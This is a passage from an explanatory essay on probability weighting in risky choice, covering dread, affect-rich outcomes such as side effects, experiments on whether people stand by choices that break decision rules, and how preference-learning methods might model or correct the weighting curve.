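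Many Labs 2 did not test the shock, and imagined shocks may differ from real ones. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave 37 people real shocks to the foot. Each person first had 120 trials with shocks of four strengths and several probabilities. They then made 60 choices, such as between a one-in-six chance of a strong shock and a one-in-three chance of a milder one, and waited eight seconds after each choice to learn whether they would be shocked. The median parameter for Tversky and Kahneman's one-parameter version of the curve was 0.685, where 1 gives a straight line. Tversky and Kahneman had found 0.69 for hypothetical losses of money, so the prospect of pain did not flatten the curve further. However, these people had already felt the shocks many times, and none of the probabilities was below one in six.

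### Side effects matched in money

An experiment can isolate the effect of feelings only if the affect-rich outcomes and the money outcomes are worth the same to the person choosing. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, matched them for each person. Students imagined two equally effective drugs, one of which was certain to cause a side effect, and said how much more they would pay for the one without it. The median was 50 Swiss francs to avoid memory loss and 10 to avoid fatigue.

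The students then chose between drugs with uncertain side effects. Someone who had priced fever at 20 francs and insomnia at 25 might choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia. In another part of the session, the same person would choose between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. A second study used hotel amenities, such as a sea view, instead of side effects. A third used side effects again but hid the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes that people had to click on.

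Pachur and colleagues checked whether each person's choices were closer to maximising expected value or to a rule that ignores probability. For losses, that rule is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is less bad, and for gains it is maximax, which means choosing the option with the better prize.

| Outcomes | People | Choices that reversed | Expected value: money | Expected value: affect-rich | Probability ignored: money | Probability ignored: affect-rich |
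|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 40 | 46% | 60% | 30% | 5% | 45% |
| Hotel amenities | 80 | 37% | 94% | 59% | 4% | 39% |
| Side effects behind boxes | 96 | 43% | 73% | 20% | 21% | 76% |

These reversal rates are very high. In the first study, people chose the option with the higher expected value in 61% of the money problems and 49% of the side-effect problems. If each person's two answers were unrelated, we would expect reversals about 50% of the time. The same calculation gives about 36% for the second study and 47% for the third. A learner that knew someone's choice between two monetary losses could therefore infer very little about their choice between the matching side effects.

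The reversals were partly systematic, though. In 86% to 90% of the reversals where the two rules disagreed, people followed expected value with money and ignored probability with the affect-rich outcome.

### Is it the feeling or the lack of a number?

Besides arousing different feelings, side effects are harder than money to combine with a probability. A person can multiply 25 francs by 10%, but there is no obvious way to do the same with insomnia. In *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argue that this difficulty, rather than emotion, makes people less sensitive to the probability of things other than money. In one of their experiments, people who first put a price on an item then responded to its probability just as they did with money. However, the items were ordinary consumer goods, which arouse little feeling.

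Suter, Pachur and Hertwig tested this explanation on side effects in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (2015). Their 82 students made 44 choices between drugs and 44 matching choices between losses of money. For half of the students, each side effect appeared with the price the student had given for avoiding it. Showing the price made no detectable difference. Across both groups, people chose the same option in the two versions only 55% of the time. So the missing number is probably not the main cause when the outcome is unpleasant enough.

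The prices could also be wrong. *Head versus heart* reports that many Americans reject harmless things, such as fudge shaped like dog faeces, while knowing they have no good reason to. They are much less likely to admit such a reaction when asked how much they would pay to avoid the thing. Asking for a price may similarly lead people to understate how much they mind a side effect. Suppose insomnia is really 1.6 times as bad as fever for the person above, instead of 1.25 times. A 10% chance of insomnia is then worse on average than a 15% chance of fever, so a person who takes full account of the odds will choose the fever. Pachur and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the prices with people's ratings of how upset each side effect would make them. They found much the same split between the two rules.

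A cleaner test keeps the outcome the same and changes only the feeling. In *Feeling the numbers*, Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero (2014) asked people about insuring an object against loss at various probabilities. Some read a neutral description of the object, and others read one designed to arouse feeling. The second group overweighted small probabilities more, and fear statistically accounted for the difference. A third group read the emotional description, then thought about how they would cope with the loss and what good might come of it, and they didn't show the extra overweighting. Everyone was deciding about the same kind of insurance, so the lack of a number can't explain these results.

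### Distorted weights or no weights?

Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that people still weigh the probability of an affect-rich outcome, but along a flatter curve. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested a more drastic effect, probability neglect, in which people focus on the outcome and disregard its probability. Suter and colleagues compared the two by fitting prospect theory and minimax to each person's choices. In the group that saw no prices beside the side effects, prospect theory fitted 95% of people best when they chose between losses of money, and minimax fitted nobody best. When they chose between side effects, prospect theory fitted 29% best and minimax 31%, and neither did better than random guessing for the remaining 40%.

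The evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. The comparison penalises prospect theory for having four adjustable numbers where minimax has one, so with 44 choices, prospect theory has to fit about 11 points better than minimax to come out ahead. Lower scores are better, and prospect theory's average score for side effects was 44 before the penalty and about 59 after it, barely better than the 61 for guessing. So some people classified as using minimax may have given probability a little weight.

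The two explanations are also less distinct than they sound, because a completely flat curve amounts to minimax. In the two-parameter formula from the first section, the average slope fell from 0.49 for money to 0.34 for side effects, and the elevation rose from 1.72 to 5.58. The table shows the weights these averages imply. Its last column comes from a hypothetical person who perceives every probability correctly.

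| Chance of the bad outcome | Losing money | Side effect | Person who dreads any chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Suter and colleagues interpreted the higher elevation as greater risk aversion. But each option in their experiment had only one bad outcome, so raising all the weights by the same factor would not change any choice. Only the ratio between the weights matters. With money, the weight for a 95% chance is three times the weight for a 5% chance, but with side effects it is only 1.4 times as large. The high elevation may therefore be another sign that probability had little influence on the choices.

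### When dread is part of the outcome

The person in the last column is facing a possible electric shock. Waiting with any chance of a shock hanging over them is as bad for them as losing $6, whatever the odds. The shock itself is as bad as losing $4. They would therefore pay

$6 + p × $4

to remove a risk with probability p. That is $6.04 for a 1% risk and $9.96 for a 99% risk, not far from the median prices of $7 and $10 in the original shock experiment. This person reads 1% as 1% and has a straight risk function r. The dread is a cost they bear while they wait, even if the shock never comes.

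Pachur and colleagues cite some physical evidence for this kind of dread. In a 1975 experiment by Elliott, people's heart rates as they waited for a shock were the same whether its chance was 50% or 100%.

A learner that ignored dread would see that the person would pay $10 to avoid a shock that was certain, and infer that they gave the 1% risk a weight of 0.60. If it then treated this overweighting as a misperception, it would value removing the 1% risk at 10 cents and turn down an offer to remove it for $3, leaving the person $3.04 worse off. If the learner instead assumed dread, but the person had only misperceived the 1% risk, accepting the offer would waste $2.90.

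Dread also changes how much different reductions in risk are worth. Cutting the risk from 99% to 1% is worth $3.92 to this person, but removing the last 1% is worth $6.04, because the dread stops only when the risk is gone.

With side effects, dread can lead to the same choice as neglecting probabilities. Suppose three-fifths of what someone would pay to avoid a side effect is for dread, which they feel in full however likely the side effect is, and the rest is for the side effect itself. They would then pay 13.20 francs to avoid a 15% chance of the 20-franc fever, 12 for dread and 1.20 for expected harm. They would pay 16 francs to avoid a 10% chance of the 25-franc insomnia, 15 for dread and 1 for expected harm. So they choose the fever, which is also the minimax choice, although the insomnia has the lower expected loss and they took the probabilities fully into account.

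The experiment with real shocks fits this less well. Both options carried some chance of a shock, so a fixed dread of any shock would not have affected people's choices. But if stronger shocks had aroused more dread, people would have favoured the milder shock whatever the odds, and the fitted curve should have been flatter than for money. Perhaps eight seconds was too short for much dread to build up.

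Pleasant anticipation can have the same effect. A person who gets $8 worth of hope from any chance of winning $100 would pay $13 for the 5% ticket. But they would also pay $103 for a 95% chance, which is more than the prize. The person in the running example pays only $86.50 for that chance, so hope alone can't explain the whole inverse-S.

### Should an adviser respect the dread?

Dread can be real even when it rests on a misperceived probability. Someone may dread a 1% risk as much as a 99% risk because they have no feel for how rarely a 1% chance comes up, and watching simulated draws might calm them. The adviser should take the dread into account while it lasts, but easing it may be better than paying $3 to remove the risk.

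The people who thought about how they would cope with losing the insured object may have done something like this. They may also have minded the loss itself less, and the two effects should change prices differently. For the person facing the shock, halving the dread takes $3 off the price of removing either risk. Halving the pain of the shock takes 2 cents off the price for the 1% risk and $1.98 off the price for the 99% risk. *Feeling the numbers* reports less overweighting of small probabilities, which looks more like a fall in dread, though people who had calmed down may simply have paid more attention to the odds.

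Numeracy seems to affect the feelings themselves. After the coping exercise, the more numerate people in that study had feelings that varied more with the size of the risk, and their weights were closer to a straight line. A numerate person's dread may shrink as the odds improve, while another person's stays at $6. This could make the less numerate person's curve flatter even if both read the probability correctly. Feelings unrelated to the gamble, like the moods in Traczyk's hypothesis about less numerate people, are easier to judge, because an adviser has no reason to let a bad mood from the morning's news affect how much insurance someone buys.

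### Neglect, attitude or dread?

People may also deliberately give a different weight to risks that arouse strong feelings. Someone might say that they take chances with money but not with their memory, and stand by giving a high weight to a 5% risk of memory loss. Minimax is harder to defend, because following it would mean accepting a 98% chance of fever to avoid a 0.3% chance of something slightly worse.

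Several tests could separate neglect, deliberate weighting and dread. The table lists the results each explanation predicts for the person facing the shock.

| Test | Probability neglected | Weighted on purpose | Dread is part of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track what people look at | Fewer looks at the odds | As many looks as with money | Could be either |
| Ask for the probability just after the choice | Often wrong | Right | Right |
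| Point out the probability before the choice | Price moves | Price stays | Price stays |
| Make the draw, and any shock, immediate | Price stays | Price stays | Price to remove a 1% risk falls to 4 cents |
| Offer an earlier draw at the same odds | Worth nothing | Worth nothing | Worth up to $6 |

Pachur and colleagues' third study recorded which boxes people opened to see outcomes and probabilities. With money, people opened outcome boxes 5.6 times per problem and probability boxes 5.5 times. With side effects, they opened them 4.5 and 4.0 times. The share of looks that went to probabilities fell only from 50% to 47%, and people still opened as many probability boxes, on average, as there were on the screen. Most people evidently saw the odds, so if they neglected them, they did so after reading them. *Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment* describes how this could happen: people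 who are not thinking in terms of probability may follow a rule based on other features of the situation, even when it leads them to the option less likely to give them what they want.

Asking people to recall the probability has a similar limit, since someone can remember "10%" without having used it. Comparing recall after side-effect choices with recall after money choices would at least show whether strong feelings made people less likely to remember the probability.

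Removing the wait is the most informative test, because it changes the dread but not the odds or the shock. It works best with real outcomes, as people who only imagine a shock may not notice that the wait has gone. Suppose someone would pay $6.04 to remove a 1% risk of a shock tomorrow, but only $1.50 if the draw and any shock would follow within a second. The $4.54 difference comes from the wait. If the shock itself is as bad as losing $4, its expected cost is 4 cents, so the other $1.46 could come from risk attitude, misperceived probability or dread felt during that second. The adviser doesn't need to know the source of that $1.46 to respond to an offer to remove the risk for $3. It should accept if the shock would come tomorrow, when removing the risk is worth at least $4.58 (the $4.54 plus the 4 cents), and decline if the shock would come at once, when removing the risk is worth at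 most $1.50.

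## Do people stand by their choices when shown what they imply?

An adviser can also ask the person who pays $13 for the 5% ticket whether they stand by that price. The most direct test of endorsement is to show people what their choices imply and let them change their minds. Researchers have run such tests since the 1960s, though mostly on the rules behind expected utility theory rather than on the weighting curve.

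### Arguments about the sure-thing principle

The early experiments concerned the sure-thing principle, which people break in the Allais paradox. Suppose 100 numbered tickets decide the payout in each of the paradox's two problems. The problems then differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay, which is $1 million in one problem and nothing in the other, whichever option a person picks. Under the principle, people should ignore those 89 tickets and so choose the same way in both problems.

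In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people choices like these, showed them written arguments for both answers and then interviewed them. They moved towards the principle during the interviews, but an experimenter who explains an argument face to face may also be pushing people to accept it. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky left out the interview. Each person read an argument against whatever they had chosen and then chose again. The second time, 17 of the 29 participants broke the principle in the way Allais had thought reasonable.

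Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the sample was small and the choices hypothetical, but that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result by modern experimental standards. In the rerun, about 40% of people broke the principle before reading an argument, and about 40% broke it afterwards. Many people changed their minds, but about as many started breaking the principle as stopped. The violations also became less random. They were split fairly evenly between the two possible directions at first, but by the end most were in Allais's direction.

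This suggests that people give up violations they can't justify, and keep or even adopt those they have heard a good reason for. But everyone had read only the argument against their own choice, so some who switched may just have followed advice.

### Letting people choose the rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce this pressure by confronting people with rules they had chosen for themselves. One of the six rules was independence, which requires someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B to still prefer A after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. The common ratio effect breaks this rule, because dividing the chances of both prizes by five amounts to mixing each gamble with an 80% chance of nothing.

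The laboratory experiment had 110 participants, mostly students, and three stages:

1. People saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for gambles. They decided whether they wanted the rule to choose for them or would rather choose for themselves. A random draw could make this decision count for real money.
2. They made 33 choices between gambles, most of them taken from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules.
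3. Whenever their choices clashed with a rule they had selected, they saw both on one screen. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule as a control. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers A to B must switch to B once the gambles are mixed. Few people would want that on reflection, so anyone who follows this rule is probably confused or trying to please the experimenter.

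In the laboratory, 83% selected independence and 14% selected its opposite. Of those who selected independence, 75% broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a simpler online experiment with 500 people, in which 75% selected independence and 25% its opposite. The table shows how people dealt with clashes between their choices and the rules they had selected.

| Rule | Clashes | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Changed choices but still clashed |
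|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped it. The gap was larger across all six rules, where the rates were 47% for changing choices and 13% for dropping the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck count changing a choice to fit a rule as evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

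The control results undermine this interpretation for independence. Online, people changed their choices to fit a deliberately unreasonable rule just as often as to fit independence. In the laboratory, they did so less often for the unreasonable rule, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the revision may therefore reflect a willingness to go along with any rule already on the screen.

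Leaving a clash alone also doesn't show that someone stands by their choice. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they selected more rules and so faced more clashes. They left 33% of them alone at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last, which seems more likely to reflect fatigue than conviction.

The online results also give little support to the idea that clear thinking leads people to accept independence. People with below-average scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers changed their choices to fit the rule 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. This may be because people who find a choice difficult are glad to settle it with a rule. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make.

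### Rules that any weighting curve obeys

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that 55 of 86 later papers citing this experiment use it as evidence that people see their violations as mistakes or are willing to correct them. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time, accounting for some people contributing many more clashes than others. People corrected their choices reliably more often for a rule than for its opposite with only two of the six rules.

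One was transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that someone who picks A from three options should still pick A over B when the third option is gone. Despite its name, this rule is different from independence. Bayle and colleagues then tested it online with 451 new participants. Those who had selected and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite.

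Neither rule limits the weighting curve. Someone who values each gamble using an inverse-S curve and always picks the one with the highest value will obey both. People who correct these violations may be removing noise or inattention from their choices. A preference learner can then fit a more precise curve to the corrected choices, but those choices still won't show how much of the curve the person endorses.

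Bayle and colleagues found no reliable sign that people see their violations of independence as mistakes. They suggest that people may reject the rule, or may find it too complicated to recognise when they have broken it. An adviser would have reason to respect the $13 price if people reject the rule, but not if they fail to recognise that they have broken it. There were also so few clashes involving the opposite rule in the laboratory that a real difference could have gone undetected.

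### Do people break rules on purpose?

Herweg and colleagues changed the procedure in ways that made it easier to reject a rule. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence might make the ordinary ones look more attractive, and called each rule a "choice assistant". People reviewed all their choices related to a rule together, whether or not they had selected the rule or broken it.

The main analysis covered 237 people at the University of Bonn and four rules, which included branch independence but not independence. Under branch independence, if two gambles have one payoff in common, with the same probability, replacing that payoff with another in both gambles shouldn't change which one a person chooses. The sure-thing principle requires the same in the Allais paradox, and non-linear probability weighting can violate it. Only 40% of people wanted branch independence to choose for them,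 and about 40% broke it at least once.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person still broke the rule after the review and didn't want the rule at the end, and a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it. Across the four rules, about 70% of the violations that fitted one of these definitions were intentional. Intentional violations also significantly outnumbered mistakes for branch independence on its own.

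However, the method used in Bonn could exaggerate how many people truly reject a rule, because someone who never selected the rule and clicked through the review without thinking would count as breaking it intentionally. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't show people their violations of rules they hadn't selected, so their method could miss some who truly reject a rule.

People who break a rule even after considering it may not be endorsing probability weighting. Herweg and colleagues chose gambles in which breaking a rule could spare people regret. Someone may avoid an option because they would hate to win nothing when the other option would have paid €30. That person is comparing outcomes, and a learner that attributed the choice to probability weighting would make bad predictions when the same gambles paid out on separate draws.

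### Reconsidered retirement choices

People may find it easier to judge their own choices than an abstract rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments, which determined how much they could spend each year from age 65. The researchers presented the same decision in several forms, such as two 50% chances in a row or a single 25% chance.

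When a student chose differently in two forms, both choices appeared on one screen. The student said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both and could change either choice, both or neither. About half of the reviews were placebos, in which the two choices already agreed.

Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure. They began with 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies between forms and ended with 8.4%. They revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the placebo pairs, so they weren't changing answers just because they were asked. But a student who wanted to look consistent would also have revised the inconsistent pairs and left the placebo pairs alone.

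People can make their choices consistent and still have a curved weighting function. Suppose someone with the inverse-S curve from the running example faces a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance of $100. If they value one stage at a time, they apply a weight of 0.455 twice and value the gamble at $20.70. They would pay $29.00 for a single 25% chance of $100. On seeing the two prices together, they could decide to pay $29.00 for either one, which removes the inconsistency but leaves the curve unchanged.

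The students also became more consistent with other rules, such as making the same choice before and after learning that they would face a decision. Given two technical assumptions, someone who accepted every rule that Benjamin and colleagues tested would have straight weighting, so the students' greater consistency is some evidence that they don't endorse the curve. But the only probabilities tested between zero and one were 25% and 50%, where the running example's prices are within $5 of expected value. The students might have been less willing to give up the extra $8 for a long shot.

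Some also kept one kind of inconsistency, continuing to choose differently depending on whether the screen showed what could have happened earlier but didn't. A person who fears disappointment might have a reason for this, because disappointment depends on what might have been. An adviser who considered only future payoffs would overlook that reason.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that reconsideration reduced the random variation in choices by 70%, with no clear change in average risk aversion. But they assumed expected utility, so the estimate can't show whether people's probability weighting changed.

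### Learning from outcomes

People can also reconsider by choosing repeatedly and seeing the results. Herweg and colleagues cite several experiments that gave people the same problems over multiple rounds, including one by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker in 2006 and another by van de Kuilen in 2009. In these experiments and in studies that let people revise their choices, choices generally moved towards expected utility, and so towards more linear weighting of probabilities.

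How the repeated choices paid out would matter for the 5% ticket. Suppose someone buys a ticket for $12 in each of 20 rounds and every round counts. They need three wins to come out ahead, so they have a 92% chance of losing money overall. They might stop buying because the losses have added up, even if they would still endorse paying $12 for a single ticket.

An experimenter could avoid this by paying for only one round, drawn at random at the end. A comparison group should face the same rounds without seeing any outcomes. If both groups' curves straightened equally, practice or further thought would be enough to explain the change. If only the group that saw outcomes changed, seeing them would have caused the change, either by giving people a better feel for the odds or by discouraging them with a run of losses.

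### Why independence is too broad a target

Independence rules out every kind of non-linear weighting, so someone can reject it without endorsing the inverse-S. They might favour the steady caution of r(p) = p², under which the 5% ticket is worth 25 cents. In that case, an adviser who took their rejection of independence as support for the $13 price would be badly wrong.

A single test of independence can also miss a curve that is far from straight. Under r(p) = p², an 80% chance of $30 is worth $19.20, so the cautious person prefers $23 for sure. When both chances are divided by five, the 20% chance of $23 is worth 92 cents and the 16% chance of $30 is worth 77 cents. The person still chooses the $23, as independence requires, but could violate independence in the Allais problems.

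People who accept independence may not realise that, if each extra dollar is worth the same to them, the rule commits them to paying exactly $5 for the ticket. They are unlikely to see this in a diagram of coloured circles, so an adviser can learn little from their choice of the rule about whether they would give up the extra $8.

### A question about the curve itself

A better question would show the person the shape of their own curve. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, and drawing a winning ball pays $100. The person in the running example would pay $13.00 for a draw from a bag with five winning balls, $38.90 if it had 40, and $52.40 if it had 60. So they value the first five winning balls almost as much as the 20 that take the bag from 40 to 60. The table compares this person with people who have other attitudes, assuming linear utility.

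| Attitude to probability | Value of going from 0% to 5% | Value of going from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight weighting | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| Cautious, r = p² | $0.25 | $20.00 |
| 9% extra weight each on the best and worst payouts | $13.10 | $16.40 |
| Inverse-S, α = 0.65 | $13.00 | $13.50 |

The adviser could show the person both amounts and ask, "Does it make sense to you to pay about the same for these two improvements?" The person could keep their prices, change any of them or say they were unsure. The adviser should offer a reason on each side to avoid pushing them towards one answer. The first five balls turn no chance into some chance, which may matter more to the person than any later improvement. But the 20 extra balls add four times as many ways to win as the first five.

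The adviser should ask this only if the person's own choices clearly imply the comparison. If someone's price for an even chance typically varies by $12 in either direction, their prices for 40% and 60% chances will probably vary about as much. The difference between those two prices then typically varies by about $17, so a single difference of $13.50 is very weak evidence. Averaging eight prices for each bag would reduce the variation in the difference to about $6.

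A placebo question would help to detect people who change their prices just to please the adviser. Under the inverse-S curve, the price of the step from 20% to 40% is $13.30, close to the $13.50 for the step from 40% to 60%. Both steps add 20 balls, so the similar prices should need no justification. A person who revises these prices as readily as the original pair is probably responding to being asked.

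Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person draws from a bag of 100 balls with no winners or one with 40, and they can improve one of the bags in advance. Replacing five losing balls with winning ones in the first bag makes their overall chance of winning 22.5%, while replacing 20 in the second makes it 30%. Everyone who wants the prize should choose the 30%, including someone who fully endorses the inverse-S. The adviser therefore shouldn't treat that choice as evidence that the person was wrong to value the two improvements about equally when each stood alone.

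If the person decides that every five balls should be worth the same, they can't keep the $13 price, because at that rate a full bag would cost $260 and it pays only $100. They would have to lower the price of the first five balls to $5. If they lower it only to $8, because they still want to pay extra for having any chance at all, that would be better evidence that they partly endorse the curve than whether they accept or reject independence.

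The adviser could ask again a few weeks later with a different prize. If the person goes back to paying too much for long shots, their earlier revision may still have been sincere, because someone with only a vague sense of 5% could overprice the new ticket too. The adviser should show them the comparison again and see whether they make the same correction.

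## How could a preference learner combine the evidence?

Several of these tests together may give a learner conflicting results. The person who pays $13 for the 5% ticket might price its riskless mirror correctly, pay $8 after seeing the odds as a picture, and still stand by the $13 after learning what it implies. The learner must then decide how much each result should count. Most existing learners don't make this decision, because they either copy the weighting curve they find in a person's choices or treat it as an error.

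### Learners that copy the curve

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people care only about expected reward or cost. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that instead infers a person's costs together with their attitude to risk, which can range from neutral to caring only about the worst case. In a driving game with ten participants, the method described behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does something similar for people who learn by trial and error, and allows for loss aversion, a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains.

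Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, fitted Prelec's curve itself. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, where each move had 50 possible outcomes, and users who said which of two moves they preferred. One learner assumed expected utility. The second estimated what the users valued along with their probability weighting and loss aversion. When the users followed prospect theory, the second learner chose much better moves. Tung and colleagues suggest that the first wrongly attributed the users' weighting of rare events to how much they minded those events. When the users maximised expected utility, the first learner did better.

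A move counts as "better" if it scores higher on the user's prospect-theory formula, so the robot does well by copying the user's curve. The most risk-sensitive users had an exponent of 0.5, which gives a collision in one of the 50 outcomes a weight of 14% instead of 2%. If real users acted this way because they mistook a 2% risk for a much larger one, a robot with a perfect score would keep stopping for a danger that would worry them less if they knew the odds.

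### Learners that discount the curve

The opposite approach is to give less weight to choices that look like mistakes. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced each choice. The learner then sets

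β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where β is how reliable it takes the choice to be, θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply reliability falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.95 for a choice with a 20% probability of bias and 0.05 for one with an 80% probability.

This made the trained models less likely to prefer biased answers, even when most of the training choices were biased. But the examples came from datasets that supplied an unbiased answer to each question, and no such answer exists for the price of a gamble. If the second model counted anything far from expected value as bias, the learner would give almost no weight to the $13 and keep the choices that happened to match expected value, so it would find a straight curve only because it had discarded the evidence of a bend.

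Treating a systematic bias as random noise can also make the learner's inferences worse. In simulations from *Human irrationality*, learners that made this mistake inferred people's goals very poorly. Learners that knew the type of bias often did much better, even when they had its strength wrong. This is encouraging for a learner that knows people misperceive probabilities but not by how much, though it is less helpful for one that doesn't know whether they misperceive them at all.

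### Learners that model beliefs

Some researchers model people's beliefs separately from their preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews models that treat people as planners who may act on false beliefs. An early example, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), jointly infers preferences, beliefs and time-inconsistent impatience from moves around a small grid. It notes that a few actions are often not enough to identify a single set of preferences.

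Planners of this kind typically maximise expected reward given their beliefs. They have no risk function r, so a learner that used such a planner to explain the $13 would have to conclude that the person overestimates a 5% chance. It would attribute the whole bend to misperceived probabilities, whereas the robot learner attributes it all to risk attitude.

Language-model assistants mostly ignore the curve and rely on what people say about their attitude to risk. *One Size Fits None* (2026) finds that self-reported risk tolerance dominates their investment advice, while age, income and time horizon have little influence. Asking how willing someone is to take risks has the advantage of involving no probability to misperceive. But the answer can't show how much weight a person wants to give a 5% chance, and it is noisy. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues gave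 seven language models the profiles of 800 American households that had answered the same risk question in 2007 and 2009. They changed only the answer. When a household's two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

### Removing the whole curve

Health economists use people's choices between gambles to measure how bad an illness is, so they needed a way to handle probability weighting. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed fitting prospect theory to people's answers, then keeping the utility function and dropping the probability weighting and loss aversion.

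The correction can be large. Suppose someone considers living with an illness to be as good as a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, expected utility theory puts the illness at 0.90. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give a corrected formula for a person who sees death as a loss compared with living with the illness:

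w⁺(0.9) / (w⁺(0.9) + λ·w⁻(0.1)),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses and λ is loss aversion. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, this is 0.712/(0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or 0.65. A cure would then be worth 0.35 instead of 0.10, which could change whether a health service pays for it.

The 2005 study tested prospect theory on 65 economics students, using five ways of measuring the same utilities. Correcting the results with the theory made them more consistent when the students compared a gamble with a sure outcome, but not when they compared two gambles. Even perfect consistency would only show that the theory describes people's answers well, since people might still endorse some of the probability weighting that the correction removes.

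The 2001 method assumes that they don't. In *Debiasing or regularisation*, the economist Robert Sugden (2022) says the method's inventors gave little justification for this assumption beyond taking expected utility to be the right standard. They described the biases as "deficiencies in our measurement instruments" rather than calling people irrational. They called their own correction a "quick and dirty" substitute for interviews in which people reconsider inconsistent choices.

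Sugden argues that the correction makes the most sense for public officials, who need a consistent measure of welfare and must justify their decisions to citizens. Private citizens are entitled to take one choice at a time. This defence of the correction is weaker for an adviser who acts for one person and can ask that person what they want.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects to the correction even if expected utility is the right standard. In *Merely Means Paternalist*, Thoma (2023) imagines two people who value cookies exactly alike. One is indifferent between 50 cookies for sure and a gamble that pays 50 on average, while the other prefers 47 for sure to the gamble. Both can satisfy expected utility theory, which allows curved utility functions. But if utility measures how much people value outcomes, removing all the weighting forces everyone to be neutral towards risk in pursuing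 what they value.

Thoma would prefer the expected-utility model that comes closest to the person's actual choices. This gives a strange result for the person in the running example, who pays $13 for a 5% chance of $100. If their prices stay proportional to the prize, the utility function has to be a power of the amount. The power that best fits their prices for 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chances of $100, by least squares, is about 0.93. That values the 5% ticket at roughly $4, less than its average payout of $5. The model can't represent both caution about likely prizes and a liking for long shots, so the best fit includes a little of the caution and none of the liking. Thoma also points out that we can't know how people would choose to correct their preferences without asking them.

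### A model with separate parts

A joint model lets the evidence determine how much of the curve to keep. It gives a person one risk function, which stays the same however they learn the odds, and a separate perception curve for each format. If all of these are Prelec curves, the risk function has an exponent b and perception in format f has an exponent a_f. The observed exponent for that format is a_f × b, because exponents multiply when two such curves combine. With linear utility, the model predicts two kinds of answer:

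price of a chance p of $100 = 100·exp(−(−ln p)^(a_f·b)) + response noise

reported probability = exp(−(−ln p)^(a_f)) + reporting noise

The learner starts with a prior, which gives the plausibility of each combination of exponents and noise before it has any answers. For each combination, it multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed prices and by the probability of the reported perceptions. It then rescales these products to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

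Prices alone would never separate a_f from b, so the model needs the reports. The endorsed price depends only on b.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same general method to study what language models prefer. It estimates their preferences together with habits such as repeating the last action, looking only one step ahead and slipping occasionally. If a habit and a preference explain the choices equally well, the preference estimate includes the uncertainty about the habit. A learner that chose the best-fitting habit first and then fitted preferences would understate that uncertainty.

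To estimate response noise, the learner needs repeated questions. In the high-stakes data that Richard analysed, people made the same choice about 70% of the time when a question came up twice. If every question were equally difficult, this would mean they picked their usual option about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70). Richard warns that fitting a curve to each person separately can mistake this noise for real differences between people. The usual remedy is to fit everyone's choices together, which pulls unusual individual estimates towards the average.

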